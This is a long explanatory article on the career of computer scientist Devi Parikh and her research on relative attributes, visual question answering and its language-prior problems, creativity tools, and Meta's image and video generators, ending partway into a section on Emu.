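# Devi Parikh: career and work from computer vision to web agents

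## Posts, honours and her own account of her choices

Devi Parikh is a computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence for about twenty years, first in universities, then at Meta and, since 2024, at Yutori, a start-up she co-founded to build AI agents that use the web. Her original field is computer vision, which builds programs that extract information from images and video. She is best known there for her part in work on relative attributes and visual question answering (VQA). Relative attributes let a program compare images by a property that people can name, such as how much a person is smiling. VQA is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. She later led research at Meta on models that generate images and video.

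Her career is interesting for its timing as well as for that work. She was publishing on computer-generated art in 2020, well before ChatGPT made generative AI a priority for large companies. In 2024 she left a senior post at Meta, and then a tenured professorship, and started again in a small firm. She has talked publicly about her career decisions more than most researchers do, so readers can compare her explanations with the dates.

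### Education and doctoral thesis

Parikh grew up in Ahmedabad, India, and moved to the United States after high school to study electrical and computer engineering at Rowan University in New Jersey. There she came across what her engineering teachers called pattern recognition and computer scientists called machine learning. She had settled on it by her second year, according to New India Abroad's *How Devi Parikh turned curiosity into a career*. Some of her student research was outside this field. The earliest journal article on her CV, from 2005, is about rubber particles in asphalt.

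She then earned a master's degree in 2007 and a doctorate in 2009 at Carnegie Mellon University. In her doctoral thesis, *Modeling Context for Image Understanding* (Parikh, 2009), she studied what a program can learn about an object from the scene around it. Cows often stand on grass and cats do not fly, so the surroundings can narrow down what a patch of an image shows. She asked when such information helps, for which tasks, and how much of it a program can learn without labelled examples.

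She concluded that context helps only when the object itself is hard to make out. She shrank photographs until the longer side measured 32 pixels, which left some faces just four pixels in all. People and a program then had to identify objects from the object alone, from the surroundings with the object hidden, or from both. In the tiny images, people did about as well with only the surroundings as with only the object, and they recognised things reliably with both. In full-size photographs, context did not improve accuracy.

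The program took images already divided into segments and scored each segment against every possible label by texture, shape and colour. It then scored every pair of labels by how often the two kinds of object had appeared together in the training images, and at what positions and sizes. Finally, it looked for the set of labels that fitted best overall. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen later published this part of the research as a journal article, *Exploring Tiny Images* (2011).

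For the other two questions, Parikh used context to pick out the most representative patches of an image, and she designed algorithms that find spatial patterns in unlabelled pictures. In her example, a set of office photographs, a monitor and a keyboard keep roughly the same positions relative to each other, so the algorithm should group them first. A chair can be anywhere, so it should join them only at the level of the whole room.

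In her thesis, she also noted that some earlier classifiers may have detected cows by looking for green grass. Models for VQA, which she worked on later, had a similar weakness, since they could often guess an answer from the question without using the image.

### University and company posts

The dates in this table come from Parikh's *Curriculum Vitae* from spring 2024. Its newest entry, from March 2024, lists her employer only as "Something New™", which became Yutori.

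| Period | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rowan University | BS, electrical and computer engineering |
| 2007 | Carnegie Mellon University | MS, electrical and computer engineering |
| 2009 | Carnegie Mellon University | PhD, electrical and computer engineering |
| Aug 2009 – Dec 2012 | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Research assistant professor |
| Jan 2013 – Aug 2016 | Virginia Tech | Assistant professor |
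| Aug 2016 – Aug 2019 | Georgia Tech | Assistant professor |
| Aug 2016 – July 2017 | FAIR, Meta's research laboratory | Visiting researcher |
| July 2017 – Aug 2021 | FAIR | Research scientist |
| Aug 2019 – 2024 | Georgia Tech | Associate professor, with tenure |
| Aug 2021 – March 2023 | FAIR | Research director |
| March – July 2023 | Meta GenAI, the company's organisation for generative AI products | Research director |
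| Aug 2023 – March 2024 | Meta GenAI | Senior director |
| From 2024 | Yutori | Co-founder and co-CEO |

Between her doctorate and her first tenure-track post, Parikh was a research assistant professor at TTI-Chicago, a small academic computer science institute with ties to the University of Chicago. People often describe the job as a postdoc. The difference matters somewhat, because she was already raising money for her own projects. In 2011 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding her work on using people to find the faults in vision systems, and in 2012 Google gave her a faculty research award. She taught very little in Chicago, and her CV records one guest lecture there.

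From 2016 she held a university post and a company post together. She explained the arrangement in Parikh (2025), *I was a senior director of GenAI at Meta*, an essay that Business Insider drew from a conversation with her. She spent a first year at FAIR, and after that she worked there, in California, in spring and summer and taught at Georgia Tech, in Atlanta, in the autumn. The CV bears this out. Every Georgia Tech course on it ran in an autumn term, from 2017 to 2020. (The essay has her as a research scientist from 2016; by the CV she was a visiting researcher for the first year.)

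In 2021 she went full-time at Meta because she had come to enjoy that job more than her professorship. She kept her Georgia Tech title for three more years, but her CV lists no teaching after autumn 2020. Her teaching had gone well at Virginia Tech, where students rated her graduate courses between 5.40 and 5.86 out of 6, against departmental averages of 5.01 and 5.16, and the engineering college named her its outstanding new assistant professor in 2015.

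The TWIML podcast's profile page, *Devi Parikh*, also lists her as co-founder of a company called Caliper, but the appointments in her CV do not include it.

### Collaborators

Parikh's doctoral adviser was Tsuhan Chen, an electrical engineer who moved from Carnegie Mellon to Cornell University. *Talk by Dr. Devi Parikh* (2023), a biography from CVPR, the main annual computer vision conference, also mentions a visiting position at Cornell that her CV leaves out.

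C. Lawrence Zitnick, then at Microsoft Research, sat on Parikh's thesis committee. She had interned at the company in the summers of 2007 and 2008, and she returned as a visitor in 2010 and 2015. They wrote papers together for more than a decade, on tiny images, VQA, sketching and, in 2021, a dataset for research into chemical catalysts.

Parikh was a visiting researcher in the summer of 2010 at the University of Texas at Austin, where Kristen Grauman is a professor of computer science. Their paper on relative attributes won the Marr Prize, a best-paper award in computer vision, in 2011. They later worked together on image search and on a program that suggests small changes to an outfit.

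Dhruv Batra is Parikh's husband and her most frequent co-author. By 2011 they had published a book with Chen and others on separating objects from their backgrounds in sets of related photographs. Both later taught at Georgia Tech and worked at FAIR, where Batra led research on AI for robots and smart glasses. He is now Yutori's chief scientist. Yutori's third founder, Abhishek Das, earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech and then became a research scientist at FAIR (Facebook AI, *Abhishek Das*). By then he had written papers with Parikh and Batra on VQA and on programs that hold a conversation about an image. The three had been publishing together for years when Goldman (2025) introduced them to Fortune's readers in *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you*.

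### Honours

Most of Parikh's personal honours date from 2014 to 2017, when she was an assistant professor. The projects in this table are those her CV lists for each award.

| Honour | Year | What it rewards | Her project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Research Office Young Investigator award | 2014 | Research by academics early in their careers | Describing the failures and beliefs of machine perception systems |
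| Allen Distinguished Investigator in Artificial Intelligence | 2014 | AI research that the Paul G. Allen Family Foundation chooses to fund | Learning common sense from visual abstractions |
| NSF CAREER award | 2016 | Junior faculty who combine research with teaching | Visual question answering |
| Sloan Research Fellowship | 2016 | Promising scientists early in their careers | Words, pictures and common sense |
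| Office of Naval Research Young Investigator award | 2016 | Research by academics early in their careers | Visual question answering |
| IJCAI Computers and Thought Award | 2017 | Outstanding young AI researchers | None: a prize for work already done |

The last of these is probably the best indication of how her peers judge her work, because it recognises a researcher's record and comes from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's oldest conferences. The other five mainly fund future research, and their subjects overlap a good deal. The NSF, the Navy, Google and a research institute at Virginia Tech all backed a project with the title "Visual Question Answering (VQA)". The 2016 awards therefore show that several funders thought one idea was worth funding at about the same time, rather than recognising several separate achievements. Parikh shares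 both the Marr Prize and the Mark Everingham Prize, which the VQA team won in 2025, with the colleagues who did the work with her.

The Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), the US government's highest honour for early-career scientists, does not belong among Parikh's honours. It went to Batra, who appears without her on the White House list of July 2019, under Georgia Tech and the Department of Defense. The U.S. Army's *President, Army recognize 12 early career scientists, engineers with highest honor* (2019) confirms that the Army nominated him and was funding his research; such awards averaged $1 million over five years. Parikh's CV of spring 2024 has no PECASE, which makes an earlier award very unlikely, and she is not among the nearly 400 recipients that the White House (2025) announced in January 2025. The two are easy to confuse because they shared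 a university department, several grants and many papers.

### How she explains her choices

In Parikh's account, planning played a small part in her career. An interviewer for RSIP Vision (2025), which publishes a daily magazine at the computer vision conference WACV, asked her how one of the millions of young Indians entering the workforce could become the next Devi Parikh. She doubted that she had anything useful to say, but said that pursuing things she found interesting had worked for her because interest let her keep putting in time and effort. She conceded that this was "not necessarily the most strategic career advice", and that some of what she enjoys has little impact in the usual sense.

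Her publications fit that description. In 2020 she had five papers at the International Conference on Computational Creativity, including one on generating a dance for a given song and one on a visual journal that turns a person's entries into images. This work was not an obvious way for a tenured computer vision researcher to advance her career. In 2023 she was a senior director in Meta's generative AI organisation. In the Business Insider essay, Parikh says she had not known ChatGPT was coming and would have missed opportunities if she had kept thinking of herself only as a computer vision researcher.

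That is decent evidence that she followed her interests, but much weaker evidence that other people should follow theirs, because interviewers seldom seek out researchers whose interests led nowhere. Parikh acknowledges some of this. She told New India Abroad that chance and luck had played a part, and that as a second-year student she had no idea how large the field would become.

Parikh bases her point about professional identity on her colleagues' experience as well as her own. Between 2011 and 2013, AI researchers began to see how well deep neural networks worked. These models have many layers and learn their own features from data. She recalls that some colleagues who had built their reputations on older tools were slow to switch, even though the new models were clearly better at the problems they were all working on. She applies the same lesson to job titles, saying that someone who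 sees herself only as an academic may find it hard to leave academia when other work suits her better.

Parikh says a newcomer to AI does not need a doctorate, with some exceptions. Jobs as a professor or research scientist may require one, and it makes sense for people who want an academic career or have particular ideas to explore. In her view, anyone who mainly wants to do interesting AI work could instead spend the five or six years a doctorate takes at a start-up or a large laboratory, or learn through side projects with open-source code. Yutori gives little weight to the degree when it hires. It looks for relevant experience, such as training models, and its interviews include coding problems and questions about system design.

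Parikh speaks here as an employer. She herself finished a doctorate in four years and until 2021 worked mostly as a professor and a research scientist, the two jobs for which she says a doctorate may be necessary. Her advice describes how a small company recruited in 2025 and may apply less well to research posts at universities and larger laboratories.

The advice she stresses most is to finish things, "100%, not 95%". She says many people are excited for the first 20 or 30 per cent of a project and then drop it, and that an unfinished project can't have an effect or lead to the next one. Her example is "Humans of AI", a video interview series she began in 2020, during the pandemic. She talked to about 20 AI researchers about their daily habits, strengths and insecurities. She hoped that people in the field who idealised such researchers would see that they could do as much themselves. The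 series also made her better known, and she has met people at conferences who had watched it and may not have known her research.

She returned to the theme in a keynote at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, soon after she left Meta. In the abstract for the talk, *Stories from my life*, she argued that people explain the state of technology through large shifts such as the internet, data and computing power, and say too little about the individual lives that add up to those shifts. The topics she planned to cover included following up on every thread, fleeting opportunities and curiosity about new experiences. She admitted that the talk might seem narcissistic.

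For AI Paygrades, another project from 2020, Parikh invited people to submit details of job offers they had received from AI companies. She published statistics on the offers so that candidates, who usually see only one or two, would know more about what employers were paying before they made a decision. Because the figures depend on who chooses to submit them, they are better as a rough guide for someone weighing an offer than as a measure of what the industry pays.

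## Relative attributes and visual question answering

Around the time Parikh finished her doctorate, researchers had begun to describe images by attributes such as "smiling" or "natural". Most programs treated an attribute as a yes-or-no label, but Parikh's first well-known project compared how strongly different images showed it.

### Relative attributes

Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, argued that many attributes do not divide images neatly into two groups. In their example, Scarlett Johansson is clearly smiling in one photograph and Jared Leto is clearly not smiling in another, but people are likely to disagree about whether Hugh Laurie is smiling in a third. They could easily agree, however, that Laurie is smiling less than Johansson and more than Leto. Asking people to score each smile out of ten would not help much, because they would have to agree on what each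 score means.

The program turns each image into a list of numbers, x, that describes its texture and, for faces, its colours. For each attribute, it learns a list of weights, w. It scores an image by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results (w·x). A higher score means the image has more of the attribute.

It learns the weights from pairs of images. In an ordered pair, image i has more of the attribute than image j, so w·xᵢ should be higher than w·xⱼ. In a similar pair, the two scores should be equal. Finding the weights that satisfy the largest number of pairs is too hard to compute exactly (it is NP-hard), so Parikh and Grauman adapted an approximate method from web search. It gives every pair a slack term, which measures how far the weights fall short on that pair, and then minimises

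½‖w‖² + C(Σξᵢⱼ² + Σγᵢⱼ²)

under these constraints:

- for each ordered pair, w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ
- for each similar pair, |w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ| ≤ γᵢⱼ
- every ξᵢⱼ and γᵢⱼ is zero or more.

The first term of the sum favours small weights, and C sets the penalty on slack. An ordered pair is ranked in the wrong order only when its ξ is greater than 1.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each photograph has two features, the curve of the mouth and how much of the teeth is visible. People judge that P smiles more than Q, Q smiles more than R, and Q and S smile about equally.

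| Photograph | Features | Score with w = (0.8, 0.2) | Score with w = (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 1) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Q | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| R | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| S | (2, 1) | 1.8 | 1.1 |

With the larger weights, both ordered pairs are more than 1 apart and need no slack, while the similar pair needs 0.2. With the smaller weights, the order is still right, but the gaps of 0.9 and 0.7 are less than 1, so the ordered pairs need slack of 0.1 and 0.3, and the similar pair needs 0.1. If C is 1, the smaller weights give the lower total (0.24 against 0.38). If C is 10, slack adds more to the total, and the larger weights give the lower one (0.74 against 1.23).

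A yes-or-no classifier also produces a score, but it is trained only to put images on the correct side of a dividing line, not to order the images on each side correctly.

### Recognising a category without pictures of it

With ranking scores, a program can also recognise a category from a description alone, which researchers call zero-shot learning. For each category with training images, the program calculates the average and spread of the scores on every attribute. It then uses the description to place the new category relative to the known ones.

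Suppose three people have average smile scores of 0.8, 2.0 and 3.4. If a new person smiles more than the second and less than the third, the program sets the new person's average halfway between theirs, at 2.7. If the description says only that the new person smiles more than the third, the program adds the average gap between neighbouring scores to the third person's score. The gaps are 1.2 and 1.4, so it adds 1.3 and gets 4.7. For an attribute that the description leaves out, the program uses the average score of all the training images. It also assumes that a new category varies about as much as the known ones do. It then assigns a new photograph to the category that makes the photograph's attribute scores most likely.

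Parikh and Grauman tested the method on 2,688 outdoor scenes in eight categories, such as coast and highway, and on 800 photographs of eight celebrities. They used six attributes for the scenes and eleven for the faces. The ranking functions ordered pairs of new images correctly 89% of the time for scenes and 82% for faces, compared with 80% and 67% when using scores from yes-or-no classifiers.

In the main zero-shot tests, the program trained on six categories and had to recognise the other two from descriptions. The authors compared it with an earlier method based on yes-or-no attributes and with a hybrid that placed categories the same way but used classifier scores. Relative attributes did better than both in most conditions. The advantage over the hybrid disappeared when only three categories had training images, and the hybrid did better on faces when the program learned each attribute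 from just one pair of categories. The earlier method lost accuracy much faster as descriptions of the new categories mentioned fewer attributes.

In another test, 18 people tried to match computer-written descriptions to images. Each description used three attributes, and there were three images to choose from. People's first choice was right 48% of the time with relative descriptions and 34% with yes-or-no ones. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the yes-or-no descriptions barely helped.

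The labels were a weak point because they came from one colleague, who ranked whole categories instead of individual images. If one celebrity ranked above another for smiling, the model was trained as if every photograph of the first showed a bigger smile than every photograph of the second. Ranking whole categories is reasonable for how natural a forest or a street looks, but much less so for an expression that changes from one photograph to the next.

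The paper won the Marr Prize, which the committee of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) awards every two years. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin (UTCS) called it one of the top honours for a computer vision researcher in its notice *Kristen Grauman awarded Marr Prize*. In *Relative Attributes for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication*, Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) then applied the idea to image search, where a shopper might ask for similar shoes that are "shinier", and to correcting a classifier while it learns. People could still communicate with these programs only through a short list of attributes chosen in advance, but Parikh's next major project, visual question answering, let them ask any question about an image.

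### The VQA dataset

In *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu, Parikh and colleagues proposed visual question answering as a test for AI. Many researchers were then working on image captions, but a program could write a reasonable caption from a rough idea of the scene and common word patterns. Captions were also hard to score automatically. Answering a question requires particular details about the image, and most questions have short answers that a computer can check. Some researchers had already tried similar tasks, but with restricted questions and only one or two thousand images.

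The team collected the questions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In trials, the team asked workers for questions that would stump a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and the robot version produced the most interesting questions. The final instructions described a robot that could recognise objects, scenes and expressions. Workers had to write a question that the robot probably couldn't answer but any person looking at the image could. Three workers wrote questions for each image, and each could see the earlier questions, which encouraged variety.

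Ten other people then answered each question in a brief phrase. A program's answer earns

min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

so it gets full marks if at least three of the ten gave the same answer. Suppose the question is about the colour of a sofa, and six people say "white", two say "tan", one says "beige" and one says "off-white". Then "white" scores 1, "tan" scores two-thirds, "beige" scores one-third and "grey" scores 0. In practice the team averaged this formula over the ten ways of leaving out one person, since a human answer has only nine others to match. That lowers "tan" to 0.6, and an answer that exactly three people gave scores 0.9.

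Scoring ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles, but otherwise the words must match exactly. The team rejected measures of similar meaning because they tend to treat "left" and "right" as close. With exact matching, however, a reasonable synonym can score nothing. This probably helps explain why people scored only 83.30% overall, since they scored 95.77% on yes-or-no questions but 72.67% on questions whose answers were neither yes or no nor a number.

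The dataset had 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs and another 150,000 about 50,000 clip-art scenes. The clip-art scenes let researchers study reasoning without the difficulty of recognising real objects. The table gives scores for the photographs.

| Who or what answered | Information available | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program using only the image | Image | 28.13 |
| Program that always says "yes" | None | 29.66 |
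| Program giving the commonest answer for the type of question | First words of the question | 37.54 |
| People | Question | 40.81 |
| Best program using only the question | Question | 50.39 |
| Best program using both | Question and image | 57.75 |
| People | Question and image | 83.30 |

The best program used one neural network to summarise the image as a list of numbers and another to do the same for the question. It multiplied the two lists number by number and used the result to choose from the 1,000 most common answers. It scored 58.16% on the main test set, but using the image added only about seven percentage points to the score from the question alone. The question-only program beat people who could not see the image, presumably because it had learned which answers were common in this dataset.

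The image helped with some questions far more than others. In a simpler model, adding the image raised accuracy on "what sport" questions from 37.96% to 81.12% but lowered it on "how many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%.

The team also set up an annual challenge, with the first workshop at CVPR in 2016. Competitors uploaded their programs' answers to a server for scoring. The organisers kept the test answers private and held back one set of results to spot programs that had adapted too closely to the public leaderboard.

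### Language priors and the balanced dataset

The main criticism of VQA is that a program can do well through language priors, regularities in questions and answers that let it guess correctly without using the image. Parikh and her colleagues made this criticism themselves in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016). They found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%.

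Some of this came from how the team had collected questions. Workers could see the image while they wrote, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers overall would not solve the problem, because a program could still learn which answer usually follows each opening phrase.

Goyal and colleagues therefore tried to give every question a second image with a different answer. They showed a worker the question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original. The worker had to choose one where the question still made sense but the answer changed. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the new image had to contain a woman. Ten more people then answered the question for the new image. A program that ignores the images gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong whenever the correct answers differ.

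The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-image pairs. The next table shows how accuracy changed for a question-only program and three that also used images. The last of these, MCB, had won the 2016 challenge.

| Program | Trained and tested on original data (%) | Trained on original, tested on balanced (%) | Trained and tested on balanced data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
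| Original VQA model | 54.40 | 47.56 | 51.62 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09 | 50.31 | 54.57 |
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

Programs trained on the original data lost between six and seven points on the balanced test. MCB's score on yes-or-no questions fell by almost eleven points. Training on the balanced data recovered much of the loss, partly because it had about twice as many examples. When Goyal and colleagues kept the amount of training data about the same, MCB reached 56.08%.

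The results for individual pairs were less encouraging than the average accuracy. After training on the original data, HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs. After balanced training, it used the images more but still gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%.

The balancing was also incomplete. Workers could not find a suitable second image for 22% of the original questions. Sometimes the object was too small for the similar images to include it, and sometimes the usual answer was almost always true, as with the colour of a banana. As a result, some of the questions that are easiest to answer from general knowledge stayed unpaired. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the old one.

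Balancing also left the same answers common in both the training and test data. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra, Parikh and colleagues (2017) rearranged the questions so that the common answers differed between the two. In their version of the first dataset, the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training but "skiing" in the test. On a similar rearrangement of VQA v2, MCB scored 36.33%, compared with 59.71% on the usual split. The question-only program's score fell from 43.01% to 15.95%.

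This is good evidence that the programs relied heavily on how common an answer was. MCB still scored more than twice as much as the question-only program, which suggests that it also used the images. The test is deliberately harsh, because it penalises programs for using knowledge of which answers are common, and that knowledge is useful in most real situations. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built a model that recognises what is in the image separately from deciding which kinds of answer fit the question. It did better on the rearranged data than the model it was based on.

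Parikh's group also developed a way to see which parts of an image affect a program's answer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps inside an image network, which are coarse grids showing where the network has detected certain patterns. It weights each map by how strongly, on average, the answer's score responds to small changes in the map's values. It then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves a heat map of the regions that supported the answer. The method works on existing VQA models without retraining, but the heat map is blurry, at 14 by 14 squares for some common networks.

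### Where visual question benchmarks stand now

Researchers still use VQA v2. *MCD* (2026) describes it as a standard benchmark because of its size, range and balanced pairs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that newer benchmarks have many of the same faults. For example, VSI-Bench includes questions about the size of rooms and the number of objects in them, and the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

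Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every question. On VSI-Bench, training raised the model's score by 17.9 points, even without images. On MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of academic knowledge, training made little difference. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Large language models can therefore guess correctly using general knowledge from their earlier training, which mattered less in 2015, as well as patterns in the benchmark itself.

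In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed models' scores on some tasks but lowered them by up to 60 percentage points on others. One model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

A benchmark can be made much harder to guess. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about things that people infer from an image or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit into a parking space. Three rounds of review reduced 3,466 proposed tasks to 522. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the images or videos, it scored 6.6%, about 12% of its full score. On the original VQA dataset, the best question-only program had reached 87% of the score of the best program with images.

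As in VQA, models give free-form answers in this benchmark, but another AI model marks them against written criteria. This avoids penalising synonyms, though the scores depend on how well the marking model applies the criteria.

### The Mark Everingham Prize

The VQA challenges won the 2025 Mark Everingham Prize, announced at ICCV in Hawaii. A technical committee of the IEEE, an engineering association, gives the prize. According to Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal awarded Everingham Prize 2025* (2025), it recognises a selfless contribution that has greatly benefited others in computer vision. The prize went to Aishwarya Agrawal, Yash Goyal, Ayush Shrivastava, Dhruv Batra, Devi Parikh and the project's other contributors. The citation on the VQA project's website credits the challenges with "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research". The site's acknowledgements name 31 more people,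 including Zitnick and Abhishek Das.

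## Image and video generation at Meta, and tools for creativity

Parikh began working on image generation while she was still publishing on VQA, and she co-wrote a paper on it in 2017. By 2020, before the large image and video models at Meta, she was studying how software could help people draw and design.

### Studies of creativity

Parikh makes art herself. Coleman (2021), in *Creative AI Conversations 2021*, calls her a generative artist, someone who writes rules for a picture and lets the computer make some of the choices, often at random. In 2019 an online gallery added her to the artists whose styles visitors could use to make their own pieces.

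Parikh (2020), in *Predicting A Creator's Preferences In, and From, Interactive Generative Art*, studied people's tastes in Strokes, an interactive generative art form. The program joins random points on a canvas with lines. After each line, the program has a 50% chance of closing the shape and filling it with a colour. The user chooses the palette, the number of lines, their thickness and whether they curve. Parikh wanted to know whether people's choices could predict what else they would like, in Strokes or in the rest of life.

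She recruited 311 people through Mechanical Turk and asked them to compare a default picture with versions in which she had changed one setting. Each person judged all eight changes three times, with different random points. They also answered 12 questions about themselves and their tastes, such as whether they preferred wine or beer.

People were fairly consistent. Predicting that their third choice would match their first two was right 81% of the time, compared with 62% for predicting that they always liked the default. Parikh's best model predicted a choice in Strokes from the same person's other Strokes choices with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that accuracy came from similar settings, since people who like thick lines often like even thicker ones, but the model was still 62% accurate after she removed the overlapping settings. Choices in Strokes predicted tastes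 in food, music or fashion no better than chance.

Parikh suggested that a tool could use such predictions to guide people towards pictures they like. She left open whether it should hide the less promising settings or only recommend the better ones. At 64% accuracy, recommending looks safer, because a tool that hid settings would often hide ones the user wanted.

In *Creative Sketch Generation* (2020), Ge, Goswami and colleagues moved from choosing settings to drawing. Parikh was the last of the four authors, and Songwei Ge did the work as an intern at FAIR. The team collected about 10,000 drawings of birds and 10,000 of creatures of any kind. Each worker saw a random line, added an eye wherever they liked, and imagined an animal that included both. They drew it one body part at a time, labelling each part as they went.

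The team used the drawings to train DoodlerGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which a generator that makes pictures is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. DoodlerGAN has a separate generator for each body part. Another network takes the unfinished sketch as input and selects which part to draw next, or whether to stop. This would also let the program suggest the next part of a drawing that a person had started.

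The team then showed people pairs of sketches and asked, among other things, which was more creative and which they liked better. For birds, DoodlerGAN beat the other programs and, on most questions, the human drawings. For creatures, it beat the other programs overall but not the human drawings.

The result for birds is less impressive than it sounds, because the human drawings came from crowd workers and the study left out their optional finishing details. An image classifier also recognised 69% of DoodlerGAN's birds as birds, compared with 45% of the human ones, so the program may have won partly by drawing more typical birds. Other researchers used both sets of drawings for *DoodleFormer* (2021), a model that can also sketch from a written description.

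In these projects Parikh treated AI as an aid to the person making the art. In TWIML AI's *Human-AI Collaboration for Creativity with Devi Parikh* (2020), she discussed how it could help people become more creative, and she gave a talk the next year titled *AI-assisted Human creativity* (Parikh, 2021). In her Strokes paper she used the term "casual creator" for software that people explore for pleasure, with the user in charge. Ge and colleagues proposed that a program could offer a first sketch to build on, suggest the next strokes or point out what a half-finished drawing might become, while the person still decided what to keep.

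### Make-A-Scene

It is easy to ask for a zebra riding a bicycle in a text prompt, but hard to specify the zebra's size or which way it faces. *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) lets the user add a rough layout that divides the picture into labelled regions such as "sky" or "grass".

The system converts the text, the layout and the image into tokens, which are entries from fixed vocabularies. It puts 256 text tokens first, then 256 layout tokens and 1,024 image tokens. A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, predicts the tokens one at a time. It predicts the layout before the image, unless the user supplies a layout. A decoder then turns the image tokens into pixels. In training, the team gave extra weight to faces and prominent objects, which matter most to viewers.

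To make the image follow the text more closely, the system scores each possible token both with and without the text and combines the results:

guided score = score without text + α × (score with text − score without text)

If a token scores 1.5 without the text and 2.0 with it, an α of 3 gives a guided score of 3.0. Setting α above 1 therefore raises the scores of tokens that fit the text particularly well.

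Layouts also helped with scenes that rarely appear in training data. For "a mouse hunting a lion", the system had no layout category for either animal, so the team labelled the mouse's region "elephant" and the lion's "cat".

Human raters preferred Make-A-Scene to the team's own version of DALL-E, an OpenAI model from 2021, for image quality in 81.8% of comparisons and for matching the text in 65.9%. The team compared Make-A-Scene with GLIDE, a stronger OpenAI model, only on an automatic measure, where Make-A-Scene scored slightly better. The guidance formula improved image quality more than the layouts did. Raters preferred the images made after adding the formula in 76.8% of comparisons, and those made after adding layout tokens in 57.3%.

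Meta's *Greater creative control for AI image generation* (2022) reports a separate test of control. Raters compared an image made from text alone with one made from text and a sketch. They judged the image made with the sketch closer to the sketch 99.54% of the time, which is unsurprising because the program made the other image without it. More usefully, they also judged it closer to the text 66.3% of the time. The "sketches" were region maps of existing images, so the test does not show how well the system handled people's own drawings.

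Four artists tried the system for Meta. One of them, Alexander Reben, said sketching let him suggest where things should go, and the result could still surprise him. Parikh, then a research director at FAIR, is fifth of the paper's six authors, all of whom Meta credits for the research.

### Make-A-Video

The web has billions of images with captions but no comparable collection of captioned videos. Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022), in *Make-A-Video*, got around this by using captioned images to learn what things look like and uncaptioned videos to learn how they move. Their system is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it gradually until a picture remains. They built it in these steps:

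1. They trained an image generator on a collection of 2.3 billion images with English captions. One network, called the prior, turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises an image. A decoder turns the embedding into a small picture, and two more networks enlarge it.
2. They added layers that connect frames. The existing filters combine neighbouring pixels within a picture, so after each one they placed a filter that combines the same position in neighbouring frames. They made a similar addition to the attention layers, which relate distant parts of a picture.
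3. They set the new layers to change nothing at first. At this point the network produced a set of separate images that each fitted the text but did not form a video.
4. They trained the decoder on about 10 million uncaptioned videos, 16 frames at a time. They began with high frame rates, where little changes between frames, and moved on to lower ones.
5. They trained another network to fill in missing frames. It adds four frames in each of the 15 gaps, which gives 76 frames in total.
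6. They adapted the first enlarging network to work across frames, because details invented separately for each frame would flicker. Doing the same for the second needed too much memory and computing power, so they started every frame from the same noise instead.

Suppose one of the new filters gives weights of 0, 1 and 0 to the previous, current and next frames. If a value is 10, 20 and 60 in those frames, the filter returns 20, the current value. If training changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it returns 26, and information now passes between frames. Using separate filters for space and time also reduces computation, because they need 9 and 3 weights, while a single filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three frames needs 27.

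The videos need no captions because only the prior takes text as input. During video training, the decoder takes image embeddings as input. When someone later types a prompt, the prior converts it into the same kind of embedding.

Singer and colleagues tested the system on 300 prompts collected by asking people what videos they would like to make. Raters preferred its videos to those of CogVideo, the only comparable system then open to the public, 77% of the time for quality and 71% for matching the text. Its main weakness came from training on captions for still images, which cannot teach the difference between waving from left to right and from right to left. The system also could not make longer videos with several scenes.

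The paper lists Parikh as one of seven core contributors among its 13 authors, the clearest sign in the three papers that she had a central part in the research.

### Emu

In 2023 Parikh moved to Meta GenAI, where Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) worked on making generated images more attractive in *Emu*. They trained a diffusion model on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on just 2,000 hand-picked ones.

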